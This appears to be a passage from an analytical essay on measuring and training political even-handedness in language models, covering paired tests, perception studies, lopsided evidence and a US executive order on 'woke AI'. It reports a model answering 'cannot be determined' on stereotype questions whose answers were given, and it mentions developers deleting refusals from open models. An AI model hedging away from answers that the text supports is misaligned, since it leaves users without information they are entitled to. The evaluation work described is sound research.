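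GPT 5.4 had the largest gap between the sides by default and almost none when instructed to write balanced answers. The weights were the same both times, so the gap came from how the model answers when nobody specifies a format. Each side's approval of the balanced answers was only about 6 points lower than its approval of answers written to please it. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 points.

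### Whether perceived neutrality is neutrality

People seem to be poor judges of fairness when an answer supports their own side. Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was fair. Participants' agreement was at most about 2% lower on average for a balanced answer than for a one-sided answer they agreed with. Ratings of approval, fairness and bias were so closely related that the researchers treat them as a single, ideologically motivated judgment. Surveying only liberals or only conservatives is therefore a poor way to tell whether an answer is neutral. It is more informative to compare the two groups, because an answer that favors one side will usually annoy the other.

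A model can help both sides equally without both sides approving equally of its answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on the company's paired test, yet Stray and colleagues found that the larger Opus 4.6 gave default answers that liberals liked better. These are different models, but one model could produce both results, because Anthropic's test mostly measures how well a model helps each side when asked, whereas most of Stray and colleagues' prompts were questions that let the model choose its own framing.

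Stray and colleagues hope that equal approval will also encourage accuracy, because each side will object if an answer leaves out its evidence. That is plausible when the sides disagree about the facts, but it fails when both dislike the same fact. If neither party's supporters want to hear that a popular programme costs more than it raises, both will prefer an answer that leaves this out.

Some participants rejected the idea of balance. One wrote of a balanced answer about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Few participants objected strongly to the balanced answers, but those who did were more likely to complain of false "both-sidesism". Stray replies in the 2025 essay that fairness rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold opposing views, and does not require the views to be equally good. Equal dignity is a good reason to describe a person's view accurately,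 though it gives less support for devoting half the answer to that view.

### Which views deserve a pair

A developer who tests with pairs has to choose which positions the pairs cover. Stray suggests including positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that have consequences for many people, and leaving out fringe ones. A model that hedged whenever the shape of the Earth came up would waste people's time.

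The choice of prompt and questions can determine the result. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated a Washington Post test in which Claude Opus 4.8 had given only left-leaning arguments 43.3% of the time, and found 38.0% under similar conditions. Removing a word limit reduced this to 16.7%, and removing the rest of the system prompt reduced it to 9.3%. The paper then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On those questions, Claude considered both sides every time. GPT-5.5 leaned left less than before, but it still gave only left-leaning arguments 15.8% of the time and considered both sides 81.1% of the time.

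Much of the original result therefore came from asking for very short answers and from including questions with little support on one side. But the 30% rule is also a baseline, and it is based on popularity. A false belief would get a balanced answer once enough people in one party held it, and a well-argued minority position might never get one. A developer could avoid the first problem by using the rule for values and a separate standard of evidence for facts, though many political questions mix the two.

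Pairing left with right also misses some disagreements. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide, so the researchers defined the sides separately for each issue. Their definition can handle more than two sides, whereas a paired test would need more comparisons.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Suppose one user asks what research supports the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, and another asks what research supports the claim that they don't. An honest model can cite many large studies for the second user and almost nothing sound for the first. A grader comparing the evidence in the two answers should rate the second higher, so the pair would fail as uneven. The model could pass by exaggerating weak studies or withholding strong ones, but either would make it less honest.

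Anthropic asks Claude to maintain factual accuracy, and its test covers political positions rather than scientific errors. This only reduces the problem, because the evidence on a real policy dispute can also favour one side. A tester could instead compare each answer with the best honest case for its side. If skilled human advocates persuade 12 of every 100 listeners for one side of a debate and 8 for the other, and the model's speeches persuade 9 and 6, then the model is 75% as persuasive as the advocates on each side. By this measure it is even-handed, even though it persuades fewer people for the second side. The measure would be expensive, since people would have to write and test the best cases, but it wouldn't reward a model for hiding evidence.

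The studies of public perception provide little evidence about this difficulty. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about policies, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's topics also mostly involved trade-offs between values. Neither study shows that a balanced answer is best when the dispute is about facts.

A model can also be too reluctant to reach a conclusion. In June 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Sonnet 5 on a test of social stereotypes where a short passage gives the right answer. In one example, an older man helps a younger man who is struggling to recall an event, and the model must say who has trouble remembering. Sonnet 5 answered 72.4% of such questions correctly, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6, almost entirely because it chose "cannot be determined" more often. It was also slightly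 more likely to give that answer when the correct one contradicted a stereotype. Anthropic does not attribute this to training for political even-handedness, and Mythos 5.1 later scored 89.9%. But the drop shows why a test of balance needs to be paired with questions that have definite answers.

### A government requirement of neutrality

The question of who sets the baseline became more pressing in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour ideological dogmas. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it associates with ideas such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

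In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and obtain documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and model cards. The guidance relies on these documents and does not set a passing score for any bias test.

The order combines several ideas of neutrality. It forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding ideological judgments, which requires neutral aims. A developer who deleted refusals and never checked the result could meet this requirement even if the model leaned heavily to one side. The order makes an exception for judgments that a user's prompt calls for, which is a form of deference. It also lets vendors satisfy part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, similar to the transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend.

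The order is not even-handed by the standard of the paired tests, because all the dogmas it names come from the left. Its supporters can reply that the models lean left, as both Democrats and Republicans in the perception study agreed, and that a government can decide what it buys. The models' lean justifies measuring bias in both directions, but not naming only left-wing dogmas. The government's freedom to choose what it buys is a better justification for setting requirements for a model that drafts an agency's letters than for pressuring the same company over its public chatbot. Hall, writing for Free Systems, objected that the administration had not said what counts as ideological bias, how to measure it, or what would keep the requirement from turning into censorship.

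Still, federal pressure has reached public products. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's evaluation appeared while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". By May 2026, Stray and colleagues described the companies' work on neutrality tests as a reaction to the federal mandate. The mandate can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had been training Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. But a company that wants government contracts has a reason to look harder for a left-wing lean than a right-wing one.

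### What deletion cannot supply

A refusal filter can only remove answers. If a model writes vivid jokes for one party and flat ones for the other, the filter keeps both sets because neither contains a refusal. A paired test can find the difference, and training can reduce it. Anthropic traced Mythos 5.1's improvement over Mythos 5 to humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Counting refusals would not have revealed a problem with either kind of task unless the model had been declining it.

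Training can also provide good answers on subjects where filtering leaves almost none. For each refused request about drug policy, a developer could write or generate a strong speech for each side and train on both. The teacher and grader would introduce their own leanings, as in any synthetic dataset, but the developer could check those leanings against a stated target.

Training for even-handedness still produces a default that others can change. Anthropic encourages businesses that build on Claude to adopt its published language on even-handedness, but doesn't require them to. It has also asked outside groups, including The Future of Free Speech and the Foundation for American Innovation, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression more broadly.

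A developer could use both methods, first deleting refusals and then training for equal treatment. The makers of Hermes and Dolphin would not have to design a test, because Anthropic's 1,350 pairs and its grading instructions are free to download.
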